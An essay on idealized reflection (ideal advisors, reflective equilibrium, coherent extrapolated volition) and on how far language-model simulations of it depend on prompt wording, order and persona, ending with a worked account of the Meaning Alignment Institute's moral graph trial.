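# Simulating idealized reflection with language models, and how far the results depend on the prompt

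## What idealized reflection is and how a language model could stand in for it

Idealized reflection is a process, real or imagined, that revises someone's values under better conditions of information, reasoning and time. People do a rough version of it whenever they ask what they would want if they slept on a decision or knew more about it. Philosophers use stricter versions to explain what is good for a person and what justifies a moral view, and some AI researchers have proposed one as the goal of a very capable AI system. All of these versions require some idea of where the process would end, and for most of the subject's history people could do little more than guess. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, offer a quick substitute. A researcher can describe a person, a public or a set of principles to a model, ask it to simulate the reflection, and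 get an end point in seconds. However, rewording the request may produce a different end point. Whether that is a fault depends on what reflection is supposed to achieve, and the main theories disagree about that.

### Ideal advisors

People can want things that are not good for them. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart, unaware that they are incompatible and the marriage would fail. Ideal-advisor theories, also called full-information accounts, handle such cases by appealing to a better-informed version of the same person.

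The philosopher Peter Railton gave an influential statement of the idea in a 1986 article on moral realism. He imagines A+, a version of an actual person A who has unlimited powers of thought and imagination and knows all the facts about A's body, psychology, circumstances and history. What is good for A corresponds to what A+ would want A to want if A+ were in A's actual situation. That last condition matters because what A+ wants for himself is a poor guide to what is good for A. For example, A+ doesn't want more information because he already has all of it, but he might well want some if he were in A's place.

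Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveler abroad who feels ill and craves milk. Lonnie does not realize that he is dehydrated and that milk would make things worse. Lonnie-Plus, his idealized counterpart, knows this. He also knows how distasteful Lonnie would find clear liquids, but he would still want to drink them in Lonnie's position.

Railton noted in a footnote that giving a person all that information may disturb the psychology whose interests the procedure is meant to measure. He thought this called for a theory of the interference but was not a reason for skepticism, since merely asking people about their preferences disturbs them too.

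### Reflective equilibrium

John Rawls's method of reflective equilibrium, which he set out in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), does not require a perfected advisor. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes it as "the mutual adjustment of principles and judgments", and a university course handout, *What Is Reflective Equilibrium?* (2007), breaks it into steps. Someone starts with her moral judgments and drops those she made when she was ignorant of the facts, frightened, unsure or had something to gain. She then proposes principles that would account for the rest. When a principle conflicts with a judgment, she revises one of them, and she repeats this until the principles and judgments fit together.

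Suppose she believes that people ought to keep their promises, but also that she would be right to miss a promised lunch to drive an injured stranger to the hospital. She can narrow the principle to allow for emergencies, or decide that her judgment about the lunch was mistaken. The recipe doesn't specify how she should choose.

Rawls preferred a wide version of reflective equilibrium, in which a person also weighs rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and background theories from fields such as psychology and economics. Ideally she would weigh every plausible principle, though he doubted anybody could. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he also accepted that one person may have no unique equilibrium, because her starting judgments and the course of her reflection may both affect the principles she settles on.

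### Coherent extrapolated volition

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who worries about AI systems far more capable than people, wanted a goal for such a system that would not make its programmers' moral mistakes permanent. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Giving Fred box A would honor his decision but hardly help him. Yudkowsky uses "volition" for the sense in which Fred wants box B.

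Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) applies this to humanity as a whole. The AI should act on "our wish if we knew more, thought faster", were closer to the people we wish we were, and had "grown up farther together", wherever the resulting wishes agree. Some of these conditions go well beyond correcting factual beliefs. In another of Yudkowsky's cases, Fred has decided to kill Steve. He says he is doing it to protect others, but his real motive is hatred. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he would be horrified by the plan if he hated less. Yudkowsky would therefore leave the killing out of Fred's volition.

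The proposal considers how strong and clear people's preferences are, as well as how many people hold them, so a weak and confused preference held by 60% of people might lose to a strong and clear one held by 10%. Where people's extrapolated wishes differ, the AI is meant to hold back. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement, contrasts being killed by a runaway AI, which nearly everyone would reject, with pizza toppings, on which people would go on disagreeing and which the AI should leave alone. LessWrong's *normative extrapolated volition* describes a related theory about the meaning of words, which doesn't involve AI. According to this theory, asking what is right is the same as asking where our present way of deciding would lead if we knew more and had considered more arguments.

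Yudkowsky used the term "spread" for the degree to which a person's extrapolated volition is unpredictable or random, as when we can say only that she has a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. If spread and inner conflict grew too large, he wanted the system to call a programmer or shut down safely instead of guessing.

### Does reflection discover values or choose them?

Readers of these theories disagree about whether reflection discovers what is already good for a person. Railton thinks it does. In his account, facts about Lonnie's body and tastes make clear liquids good for him, and those facts explain why Lonnie-Plus would recommend them. The recommendation is evidence that clear liquids are good for Lonnie, but it doesn't make them good for him.

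Other theorists hold that the informed desire itself makes the thing good. David Enoch, whose argument Sobel sets out to answer, objected by comparing the person to a watch. Charging a watch's battery makes sense because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If it did, any reading would be correct and there would be no point in improving the watch. Enoch asks why, then, we should improve the person whose desires are supposed to create value. Sobel answers that information shows people what an option would really be like, and that a desire deserves authority only when it responds to the option as it is. This seems a fair reply, though it justifies less idealization than many of these theorists want. It works better for the case of Lonnie's milk than for Fred's hatred, where the problem is deciding which part of Fred should prevail.

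Carlsmith, another philosopher, illustrates the worry with maps. If the true map is whatever map we would draw after thinking for a very long time, it is odd to act as if we were surveying a territory. Yudkowsky partly accepts this. He thought it unlikely that there is one grand moral theory for everyone to find, and expected that people would have to "find the answer the hard way, by making the decision". He also allowed that different reasonable definitions of volition might lead to different end points, each the best by its own standard.

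Whether Lonnie's desires are what make things good for him is a separate question from whether his present psychology fixes what he would desire when informed, and one can answer yes to both. For interpreting experiments, a narrower question is more useful: do a person's starting values, together with the relevant facts and arguments, determine where reflection ends? If they do, reflection discovers that end point, and when two runs disagree, at least one has gone wrong. If they leave several end points open, something else must determine which one is reached, and two runs can disagree without either being mistaken. Several philosophers have argued on general grounds against a single end point. Experiments with language models show what determines the end point in practice.

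### What a language model does when someone asks it to reflect

A language model takes in text and computes a probability for each word, or piece of a word, that might come next. Software picks one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A number called the random seed determines the sequence of picks. Users of commercial models often cannot set the seed, so researchers usually run the same prompt many times and look at how the answers vary. These differences between runs are called sampling variation.

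The prompt is the text that the model receives. It may include a system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives before the conversation starts. Any part of the prompt may assign a persona, which is an identity or background for the model to adopt, such as a retired nurse in Ohio or a committed utilitarian. A researcher can also use the prompt to request reflection, for example by asking for the nurse's view of assisted dying, then the best arguments against it, then the view she would hold after weighing them.

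Developers first train a language model to predict enormous amounts of human writing, then train it further on examples, ratings or written principles of good behavior. The later training makes the model more helpful and also gives it moral leanings, which differ from one company's models to another's. The considered opinion that the model produces for the nurse is therefore some mixture of the description in the prompt, what people like her have written, and the positions that training has favored.

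Yudkowsky imagined an AI with a full readout of Fred's brain, or at least a good model of his mind, whereas the typical experiment gives a language model only a paragraph. He also warned that calling a process "volition-extrapolating" doesn't guarantee that it extrapolates anyone's volition, since the same name could be given to a process that replaces Fred with a potted plant and decodes the waving of the leaves. But he speculated that very crude models of people, built on very little information, might be enough to predict some aspects of what humanity would want. We can test, at least in part, whether language models are useful in this way. One disadvantage is that they usually produce a fluent answer even when the spread of possible answers is too large, whereas Yudkowsky's system would stop and report the problem. A single answer doesn't show how many others were nearly as likely.

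### Whose values?

We can't ask what view someone would hold after reflection without specifying whose view we mean. Studies with language models differ in whose view they try to simulate, and a result about one person or group may be weak evidence about others.

One target is the values a particular person would hold after reflection, which ideal advisor theories and Rawls's method, as he first described it, also aim to find. Reflection starts from what the person now believes and wants, and she can check the result, at least when it is close to her present views. Yudkowsky thought that in ordinary life a helper should go no further than the point where a friend would readily agree. When a model helps a real person think, instead of predicting her conclusions, she still makes the decision.

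Working out a public's reflected values also requires combining the values of many people. One can extrapolate each person's values separately and then count the results, or let people influence each other first, as Yudkowsky wanted. He objected to extrapolating the person you would become "alone in a padded cell". The two methods may well give different answers. The closest thing to a real-world check is a deliberative poll, which surveys a sample of citizens before and after they receive balanced information and discuss it.

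Finally, researchers can study the model's own reflected values, meaning the positions it reaches when they tell it to criticize and revise its judgments or its statement of principles. The starting point is whatever the model acquired in training. Nobody outside the model can confirm that the result is what it "really" values, and it is debatable whether that phrase has a clear meaning for such a system. Researchers can still measure whether the answers are stable.

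The targets are easy to confuse because the outputs look alike. If a model's output is that citizens would support a carbon tax after discussion, this may be a good forecast of the citizens' views, or it may be the model's own leaning attributed to them.

### A notation for end points

A little notation keeps these possibilities apart. Write

E = F(V, P, q, s)

where

- E is the end point, meaning the values or verdict at which the process stops;
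- V is the set of starting values, whether a person's, a public's or the model's;
- P is the procedure, such as the number of rounds, who criticizes whom, and the rule for stopping;
- q is the prompt, including any system prompt and persona;
- s is the random seed.

The function F belongs to a particular model, so a different model means a different F.

Changing s alone produces sampling variation. An order effect is a change in E caused only by the order of options, arguments or speakers in q or P. A framing effect is a change in E caused by wording or point of view while the morally relevant facts stay the same.

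Convergence means that different runs or different starting points reach the same end point. Formally, F gives the same E for different values of s, or of V. This is a stronger condition than stopping, because a model might revise a text five times and then leave it alone, but stop at a different text in a second run. Since two texts rarely match word for word, any study of convergence also needs a rule for what counts as the same end point, such as an identical verdict or ranking of options.

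Invariance means that E stays the same under changes that should not matter. If t is such a change to the prompt, then F(V, P, q, s) should equal F(V, P, t(q), s). Comparing one pair of runs proves little, because a new wording alters the probabilities and the same seed may then produce different words. A sounder test is to run each version many times and compare how often each end point occurs.

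Convergence and invariance are not enough to make reflection good. A model that endorsed the same moderate position whatever it was told would converge perfectly and be invariant to everything. That would be a failure if the aim was to learn what the nurse or the utilitarian would think, because E would not depend on V.

The order of the options is the clearest example of something that should not affect the result. Sobel describes a careful test of someone's favorite ice cream, in which the tester cleans the taster's palate between flavors and varies their order, so that a trace of toothpaste does not decide the choice. New facts, however, should matter. For example, a process that left Lonnie asking for milk after he learned that he was dehydrated would be defective. For cases in between, one workable standard is to treat a factor as irrelevant if the person reflecting would regard it as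 irrelevant. People fail this standard too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a 2015 study by Schwitzgebel and Cushman in which order and framing swayed professional philosophers, and neither reflection nor expertise in the topic reduced the effect.

Personas are harder to classify, because their relevance depends on whose values the researcher wants to extrapolate. If the persona describes that person, it supplies V, and the end point should change with it. If the researcher wants to extrapolate the model's own values, telling the model to speak as a retired nurse is closer to an irrelevant influence. The order in which someone meets arguments is even harder to classify. It seems irrelevant, but Rawls thought the course of reflection might legitimately affect where a person ends up.

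## Whether reflection must have a single end point: the theoretical arguments

The order of experiences raises a similar problem for ideal advisors. Railton's A+ could perhaps learn some of what he knows about A's life only by living through it, and what he experienced first might change how he understood the rest.

### Could one advisor know everything?

Sobel raised this problem in 1994 in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, long before he defended idealization against Enoch. He started from the claims that some lives can be judged properly only by someone who has experienced them, and that experiencing one life can leave a person unable to experience another without bias. In 2009 he recalled the example of first kisses. You can't compare all the first kisses you might have had by trying them in turn, because once you have tried one, the next is no longer a first kiss.

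An advisor who lives the candidate lives one after another therefore faces an order effect. If he lives as a monk and then as a soldier, his memories of the monastery will affect how he experiences the soldier's life, and the reverse order would distort his experience differently. Sobel considered giving the advisor amnesia, so that he would forget each life before starting the next and recover all the memories at the end. Luke Muehlhauser and a pseudonymous co-author, crazy88, explain in an article on CEV why Sobel thought this would fail. The advisor judges the lives only after his memories return, and remembering the monk's life alongside all the others may be nothing like living it. The process might also drive him mad. Stipulating that he stays sane may not help, since anyone similar enough to the original person might go mad too.

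Sobel had two further objections. First, people's outlooks change over time, so each person has a series of idealized versions who may give conflicting advice, and it would be arbitrary to listen only to the version from one moment. Second, an idealized advisor used to a far better life might conclude that his ordinary counterpart would be better off dead. He would be reacting to the contrast between their lives, which is a poor measure of how good the ordinary life is.

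Connie Rosati made a related argument in 1995, which Norlin (1995) explains in a review of her article by contrasting lives with flavors of ice cream. Eating licorice ice cream doesn't change your tastes, so you can go on to try the peach. But a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of "resolute obtuseness" suit different kinds of people, and living either one makes a person more of the kind it suits. An advisor who fully appreciated both would have to be so changeable that he had no personality of his own from which to prefer either. Norlin thinks Rosati shows only that such an advisor is hard to imagine. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, is more persuaded, because the advisor would have to hold conflicting points of view at the same time.

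Rosati also doubted that people would have reason to listen to a fully informed advisor. Someone who freely points out her friends' faults may lack the empathy to see how much this hurts them. Her advisor needs that empathy to know all the facts, but she may then not care about what he wants for her. Rosati also objected that full-information accounts identify a person with her present motivations, although she may hold ideals that conflict with them. Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replied that we can count her ideals among her motivations. That seems right, but the advisor still faces a conflict between what she wants and the kind of person she wants to be, and more information may not resolve it.

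If the arguments about impossible advisors succeed, there is no fully informed verdict. An example of Shemmer's more directly supports the different claim that there are several. In it, someone's fully informed self converts to a religion, and the information permits the conversion without requiring it. Shemmer uses the case to ask what such an advisor could reasonably want for his unconverted counterpart, but it also suggests that another self with the same information could have remained an unbeliever. If reflection involves many choices like this, it has several possible end points even for an advisor who has no trouble becoming fully informed.

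### Less information or more advisors

Norlin replies that Rosati's arguments work only against accounts that require a person to know everything about her options, not against those that require her to know all she is capable of knowing. Fumagalli (2025) takes a similar approach in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*. He defends "informed" preferences, which people can form from accurate information and careful judgment, rather than "ideal" ones, which they would have with complete information and unlimited cognitive abilities. On his account, how much information people need may vary with the person and the choice, and their informed preferences may be partly inconsistent.

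Requiring less than complete information makes the advisor possible but a single end point less likely. Someone now has to decide what the person learns and when she has learned enough, and two sensible decisions might leave her with different preferences. Fumagalli quotes critics who consider even "complete information" and "unlimited cognition" to be "inescapably normative" concepts. A standard short of completeness seems to need more value judgments, since someone must also decide where to set it.

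Muehlhauser and crazy88 prefer to use many advisors. They point out that an ideal-advisor theory defines what is good for someone, so it needs a plausible answer in every case, whereas CEV is a way for an AI to find out what people value and only has to be accurate enough to lead to a good future. They borrow the idea of a parliament from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The AI would simulate many versions of a person, extrapolated from different times and along different paths, and some of them would vote and trade with one another. No version would have to live every life, so none would need amnesia, and the voting would combine their conflicting advice. They think this avoids all four of Sobel's objections except the one about being better off dead. A commenter on crazy88's article goes further and says the only limit on the number of voices is how many the available hardware can model.

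The two authors concede that no delegate could compare her own life with all the others. They also worry that if most possible lives would drive the person insane, choosing delegates at random would lead to "a vote by the mad". More importantly for convergence, a parliament reaches a decision whether or not its members agree, so the decision isn't evidence that reflection has a single end point. Fifty-one delegates could pass a motion that the other 49 find monstrous, and a different voting rule might defeat it. Adler (2016), in *Aggregating moral preferences*, raises a similar problem for theories in which the preferences of a community of idealized advisors make moral claims true. He asks whether such advisors could still rank the options differently and, if so, what the moral facts would be.

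### Choosing the procedure

So far the disagreement has been about what happens to someone who undergoes a given idealization. In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith (2021) asks how we could choose which idealization to use. He examines the view that something is valuable for a person if, and because, she would value it after some idealizing procedure.

The choice would be easy for some agents. Carlsmith imagines Clippy, a robot with the goal "maximize paperclips!" written into a particular slot in its program. Engineers could make Clippy more intelligent and better informed, then check the slot to confirm that its values had not changed. People have no such slot, because their values are mixed up with their beliefs, habits and ways of thinking, and the procedure has to make something coherent out of the mixture. We therefore can't check the procedure against a list of the person's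 true values, because the procedure is supposed to produce that list.

Suppose an altruist learns that reading a novel would turn her into an egoist, although it contains no falsehoods or direct logical errors. She now considers this brainwashing, but after reading the book she would think it had opened her eyes. Should her reflection include reading it? Carlsmith gives a more extreme case, in which he imagines a fully informed version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. This "galaxy Joe" wants a world full of light bouncing around tiny mirror-like machines, for reasons the ordinary Joe can't understand, and warns that creating happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. Carlsmith sees no obvious way to tell whether galaxy Joe has discovered something precious or has become, in effect, an alien.

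Even full information may not give reflection a single end point. Carlsmith finds it the most compelling candidate for a procedure that is best regardless of anyone's attitudes, since a person who has it has learned everything the world can teach her. But if facts can't tell us what to want for its own sake, all the facts together can't either. A fully informed person would still have to decide, for example, how much weight to give simple principles when they clash with strong intuitions, and the order in which she read books and had experiences might already have pushed her toward one answer.

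We could use the procedure that the person reflecting currently favors. However, she may be as torn about procedures as she is about values, and her preference might depend on the weather or which books she read first. This approach also treats her opinion about procedures as the one thing she can't get wrong. People sometimes reject a method of reflection because it would lead them to give up something they cherish.

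Choosing an idealization procedure by asking which one a person would favor after idealization is circular. The approval of the person who emerges from a procedure isn't enough to justify it either, because someone brainwashed into maximizing paperclips could heartily approve of the brainwashing. Adding checks leads to a regress. If we trust ten copies of a person who think for a thousand years, why not use a hundred copies, or let them think for a billion years?

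Carlsmith considers two replies. The first is that all reasonable procedures might converge if people took them far enough. This would solve the problem, but he offers it as a hope, without arguing for it. The second is to tolerate some indeterminacy. Even if his idealized selves disagreed about a great deal, probably few of them would devote themselves to eating bricks or maximizing helium, so he can be confident that spending his life eating bricks would be a mistake. The second reply seems better because it doesn't require a single end point. It suggests looking for what the end points have in common, as Yudkowsky did when he told the AI to act only where people's extrapolated wishes agree.

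One can also argue for betting that reflection has a single end point. If it does, you gain by deferring to that end point, and if it has many, they have equal standing and you lose nothing. This argument works for someone whose values are still largely unformed. Someone with firm convictions has more to lose, because she might give them up for the result of a process that could just as well have ended elsewhere.

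Carlsmith argues that even perfect convergence would not bind anyone. A friend of his was distressed by the thought that his own idealized self might resemble Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith answers that the friend could refuse to follow that self and work toward a different ideal. He concludes that people must sometimes create their values by choosing. They can still consult imagined, wiser versions of themselves, but they have to decide which ones to trust.

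### Poor reasoning and real ties

Carlsmith's argument is about reflection procedures that all have some merit. Reflection can also reach different end points because a procedure is bad. A small example shows how to distinguish these two cases.

Suppose someone has three commitments:

- A: keep other people's secrets.
- B: answer every question fully.
- C: spare people needless pain.

A conflicts with B because her friends ask about one another's secrets, and B conflicts with C because full answers sometimes hurt. A and C are compatible. She weights the commitments 3, 4 and 5 according to how much they matter to her. Whenever two conflict, she drops the lighter one.

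If she looks at A and B first, she drops A. She then compares B with C and drops B, so only C remains. If she looks at B and C first, she drops B, which removes A's only rival, and she keeps both A and C. In the first case, she dropped A because it conflicted with B, but didn't reconsider A after dropping B. A search through every consistent set would have found that A with C scores highest, at 8, compared with 3 for A alone, 4 for B alone and 5 for C alone. The order effect is a fault of the procedure, since her weights favor keeping A and C.

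If the weights are instead 3, 6 and 3, B alone scores 6 and A and C together also score 6, so a better search cannot break the tie.

| Weights of A, B, C | Result if she checks A–B first | Result if she checks B–C first | Best consistent set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 4, 5 | C | A and C | A and C (8) |
| 3, 6, 3 | B | B | tie between B and A with C (6 each) |

Her original rule gives B in either order, because B is heavier than each of its rivals taken separately. A researcher who changed the order to test the rule would see no effect, and might wrongly conclude that her values determine the answer, when in fact they leave a tie.

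She could break the tie by adopting another standard. She would keep B if she protected her heaviest commitment, but A and C if she gave up as few commitments as possible. Both standards are reasonable, and the weights don't favor either, so she again faces Carlsmith's problem of choosing a procedure. Real people also can't measure their commitments so exactly. If B's true weight were 5.9, A and C together would outweigh it, but she could hardly tell 5.9 from 6.

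### Reflective equilibrium as coherence

Philosophers have built more elaborate models of this kind of adjustment. Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, trace this work to Beisbart's 2021 model, which combines classical logic with optimization. Dellsén introduced random elements in 2024. Others have run simulations to study when the equilibria of different people in a group converge. Lohse's 2023 simulations represent beliefs in formal logic, while Baumgaertner and Lassiter's, from 2024, use simple classifiers (programs that sort cases into categories). According to Qiu and colleagues, all these models use very simple sets of beliefs and usually leave out learning, so they are hard to apply to a language model.

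Qiu and colleagues' own theory tries to explain why some methods make a language model more accurate even though nobody supplies the correct answers. In debate, for example, models argue for different answers, while internal coherence maximization searches for a set of answers that support one another. Some of these methods have matched training on correct answers. Qiu and colleagues argue that all of them maximize coherence, either exactly or approximately.

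To measure coherence, take a policy, which assigns one answer to every question. Multiply the probability that the model gives to the first answer by the probability of the second given the first, and so on:

P(policy) = p(a₁) × p(a₂ | a₁) × p(a₃ | a₁, a₂) × …

Coherence is the base-2 logarithm of this product. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.8 to the answer that whales are mammals and, given that answer, 0.9 to the answer that they nurse their young. The pair has a probability of 0.72 and a coherence of about −0.5. If the second answer is instead that whales don't nurse their young, the pair has a probability of 0.08 and a coherence of about −3.6. The first pair, in which each answer makes the other more likely, is more coherent.

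The theory assumes that the order of the questions doesn't matter. If the model starts with nursing, the probabilities might be 0.75 and 0.96, but their product must still be 0.72. Bayesian reasoning, which updates probabilities by fixed rules as evidence arrives, satisfies this condition exactly. A language model with earlier answers in its prompt satisfies it only approximately, because the prompt has to put them in some sequence. Qiu and colleagues say it is unclear how well the condition holds in practice, but they expect it to be a reasonable first approximation when the sequence is well mixed.

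Coherence then serves as a safeguard against overfitting, which happens when a model fits the known examples but does badly on new ones. Given N questions with known answers, the method looks for the policy with the highest value of

(share of known answers it gets right) − √[(−2 log₂ P + log₂ e + log₂(1/δ)) / 2N]

where P is the policy's probability before anyone looks at the known answers and δ is the accepted risk that the guarantee fails. Less coherent policies have a lower P and incur a larger penalty. The penalty matters most when there are few known answers. For a policy with log₂ P = −50 and δ = 0.05, it falls from about 0.73 with 100 known answers to 0.07 with 10,000.

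By the main theorem, the P closest to the process that generates the correct answers gives the best lower bound on worst-case accuracy among all penalties of this general kind. Qiu and colleagues argue that the best available approximation to that process is a pretrained language model, one that has learned to predict a huge amount of text. This also solves their puzzle about supervision, because the information about which answers are correct was already in the model and the search for coherence draws it out. How far coherence can replace known answers remains a conjecture in their paper.

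Checking every possible policy would take far too long, so Qiu and colleagues use Gibbs sampling. The algorithm picks a question, draws a new answer in light of all the other current answers, and repeats, much like a person moving back and forth between her judgments. Under mild conditions, the process settles into a probability distribution over policies and spends most of its time on highly coherent ones. The distribution can include several policies.

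The experiments are preliminary. Measures based on coherence tracked truthfulness better than a language model acting as judge. A comparison of different sources for P was also consistent with the theory, but the experiments did not directly test coherence against other kinds of penalty.

### Would coherence improve values too?

Qiu and colleagues think their results support reflective equilibrium by linking it to accuracy and truthfulness. This is plausible for factual questions. But the theorem defines accuracy as the chance that a policy's answer matches one from the process that generates correct answers, so to apply it to moral questions we first have to say what that process is.

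If it is whatever produces the moral judgments that people write down, a pretrained model is a good guide to those judgments, but an accurate policy would reproduce them, including shared prejudices. If it is instead ideal reflection, we can't tell how well a pretrained model approximates the results, because nobody has a sample of them. The theorem would still be true, but we couldn't know whether the model satisfied its main condition.

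There may also be more than one set of correct answers. Imagine two moral outlooks that are equally common and disagree on 40% of yes-or-no questions. A policy that follows either outlook throughout will match a randomly chosen outlook on all the questions where the two agree and, on average, on half of the others, which gives an accuracy of 60% + 20% = 80%. A policy that switches between the outlooks at random also scores 80%. Coherence rules out the mixture, because nobody holds it, but doesn't favor either outlook. In Qiu and colleagues' formula, the probability of a policy is proportional to 2 raised to the power of its coherence times a constant, so two equally coherent policies are equally likely whatever the constant is. The tie between B and A with C would also remain if their total weights were coherence scores.

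The assumption about order is a bigger problem. If a model's moral answers depend on which question comes first, the same set of answers can have different coherence scores in different sequences. A process that maximizes coherence might then reach a different end point when only the order changes. We can't use the theory to estimate how often this happens, because it assumes that order has no effect.

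Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, doubt that coherent values are good enough, because even coherent and locally legitimate preferences often lead to dysfunctional societies. They would train AI systems to be competent within limits set by factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, and let values vary only within those limits. Factual accuracy is the easiest of these to check against the world, for example by scoring forecasts, but Kazeev and Phan defend the limits as what people aspire to when they reflect on the AI they would want to encounter. Their argument therefore also relies on partial convergence, and it would be challenged by someone who rejected the limits after careful reflection.

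### Alignment as wide reflective equilibrium

Brophy (2025), in *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment*, proposes to use Rawls's method more directly. He thinks the companies that train language models already do something similar. They begin with messy human judgments, filter them, introduce general principles, test the model's behavior and make corrections. His main example is Constitutional AI, a method from the AI company Anthropic in which a model criticizes and revises its answers using a written list of principles. Brophy objects that the principles change the answers, but a compelling judgment about a case can't change the principles. He wants developers to be able to revise both.

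For example, in Brophy's account, Rawls revised the principle that whatever the majority wants is just. The principle may look plausible at first, but it conflicts with the judgment that people have a right to freedom of conscience.

Brophy accepts that this process can have more than one equilibrium. He replies that we can compare equilibria as scientists compare theories, by their scope, simplicity, explanatory power and fit with the evidence, and he suggests that some remaining disagreement may even be a virtue. Carlsmith's essay raises a difficulty for this reply. Simplicity is a good guide in science if the truth is often simple, but unless there is a moral truth to find, it's unclear why simpler values should be better. Scope and simplicity can also conflict, and then someone has to decide which matters more.

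The background theories in wide reflective equilibrium may do more to narrow the range of end points. Brophy, following the philosopher Norman Daniels, says that these theories should have support that is largely independent of the moral views they test. Research on framing effects, for example, can give someone a reason to distrust a judgment that she would drop if the question were worded differently. That would rule out some end points without assuming which values are right. A language model has more difficulty meeting the independence requirement on its own, because it learns about psychology and forms its moral views from much the same text. Developers could help by giving it experimental results about its own answers, including how they change with the wording.

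## Studies with human participants: the moral graph and assisted reflection

Brophy would leave most of the adjusting to developers and models. Members of the public could instead reflect for themselves while a language model asks the questions, and they could reject conclusions that don't fit. The Meaning Alignment Institute, a research group, built a method of this kind called moral graph elicitation and first tried it in 2023 with a grant from OpenAI. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) describe the full procedure in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* They contrast it with CEV, in which an AI has to infer what wiser people would want. They prefer to ask people what they care about and record the answers in a form that anyone can inspect and a developer can use to train a model.

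### From an answer to a values card

Each participant first picks one of three questions that someone might ask ChatGPT: a Christian girl asks what to do about a possible abortion, a parent asks how to make a ten-year-old do his homework, or a user asks what weapons the January 6 rioters used. The participant then writes what ChatGPT should consider when it replies.

Many people answer with a rule or a slogan. GPT-4, an OpenAI model, then asks about the value behind the answer. Its prompt suggests asking what the participant pays attention to in similar choices, what good thing a rule is meant to protect, when she has lived by the value, or what somebody she admires would notice.

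These questions follow from a definition of value that Klingefjord and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Charles Taylor. A value is something a person looks for when choosing, and not merely as a means to something else. Someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend may want a place that is open and suits an intimate conversation. Intimacy counts as a value here, but being open is only a practical requirement.

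Another prompt turns the conversation into a values card, with a title, a short summary and a list of things to attend to. The lists are meant to distinguish values that share a name. For example, one card about honesty lists precise wording and openings for the other person to speak, while another lists whether the speaker's words match her inner sense of the truth. Participants can ask for changes until they are satisfied. In the trial, 97% of participants got as far as receiving a card.

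Before showing a new card, the software looks for existing cards with similar lists and asks the model whether any of them expresses the same value. It merges two cards only if the model judges that people following them would attend to exactly the same things, and that the person who wrote one would feel the other fully captured what she cares about. If it finds a match, the participant sees the existing card instead of her own and says how well it represents her. When the researchers checked these merges with participants afterwards, 95% felt well represented.

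### From cards to a graph

Participants next judge whether moving from one card to another would make someone wiser. Klingefjord and colleagues define card B as wiser than card A in some context if a person who has learned to choose by B no longer needs A, because B clarifies what mattered about A or balances it with other concerns. A model writes the contexts, such as "when motivation is an issue".

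To make the judgment easier, GPT-4 writes a short story about someone who made the change. In one story, the narrator used to rely on discipline and felt exhausted. After a chat with a friend about astronomy, the narrator read eagerly for hours and concluded that curiosity worked better. To build a story, the model first names something that both cards are really about, then explains what the person came to understand, and then adapts the items on the old card's list to the new card. Each participant reads three stories and says whether the person in each became wiser, or answers "not sure".

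If most participants agree, the researchers draw an arrow, or edge, from the less wise card to the wiser one. The Meaning Alignment Institute's *OpenAI x DFT*, a 2023 report on the same trial, adds that they drop an edge if a substantial minority thinks it should point the other way, or if the answers are too scattered.

The wisest cards are those that score highest on PageRank, an algorithm developed for ranking web pages. A card scores well if arrows lead to it from other cards that score well:

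score(v) = (1 − d)/N + d × Σ score(u)/out(u)

Here N is the number of cards, the sum covers every card u with an arrow to v, and out(u) is the number of arrows leaving u. The constant d is usually 0.85. A card with no outgoing arrows shares its contribution equally among all the cards.

An invented graph for the homework question has four cards: firm rules, discipline, curiosity and shared purpose. Participants agree that curiosity is wiser than both firm rules and discipline, and that shared purpose is wiser than curiosity. No arrows lead to firm rules or discipline, so both get the same minimum score, b. Curiosity gets b + 0.85b + 0.85b = 2.7b. Shared purpose gets b + 0.85 × 2.7b, or about 3.3b. The scores must add up to 1, so b is about 0.125.

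| Card | Arrows leading to it | Score | Score if nobody had compared curiosity with shared purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm rules | 0 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| Discipline | 0 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| Curiosity | 2 | 0.34 | 0.47 |
| Shared purpose | 1 | 0.41 | 0.18 |

Shared purpose wins although more arrows lead to curiosity, because curiosity passes on the support it receives. The Meaning Alignment Institute's *Introducing Democratic Fine-Tuning*, the 2023 proposal for the trial, defends this with an example. If Alice thinks Betty's card is wiser than her own, and Betty thinks the same of Carla's, we might count Alice as supporting Carla's card too, since she trusts Betty's judgment on the matter. This is reasonable up to a point, but Alice may never have seen Carla's card and might think it a mistake. The institute suggested a setting that controls how far to follow such chains, but someone would have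 to choose its value. The last column shows how much can depend on one comparison, since curiosity wins easily without it.

### What the 500 participants agreed on

For the trial, the researchers recruited 500 Americans online to match the population in age, sex and political affiliation. The median participant took 15 minutes. The resulting graph had 85 cards and 100 edges.

In a survey afterwards, 89.1% of participants felt well represented. The researchers showed participants their own card next to one that others had judged wiser and one that others had judged less wise, and 89% said their card had ended up in a fair position. 70.3% said they had learned something about other people's values, and 75.2% said they had gained respect for the other participants.

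An appendix to the paper describes the 89% differently, as the share of people with a "less wise" card who endorsed the winning card ahead of their own. That would be much stronger evidence that people accept the end point. But the question about fairness supports only the weaker claim that people thought their cards were treated fairly, and someone can think that and still prefer her own card.

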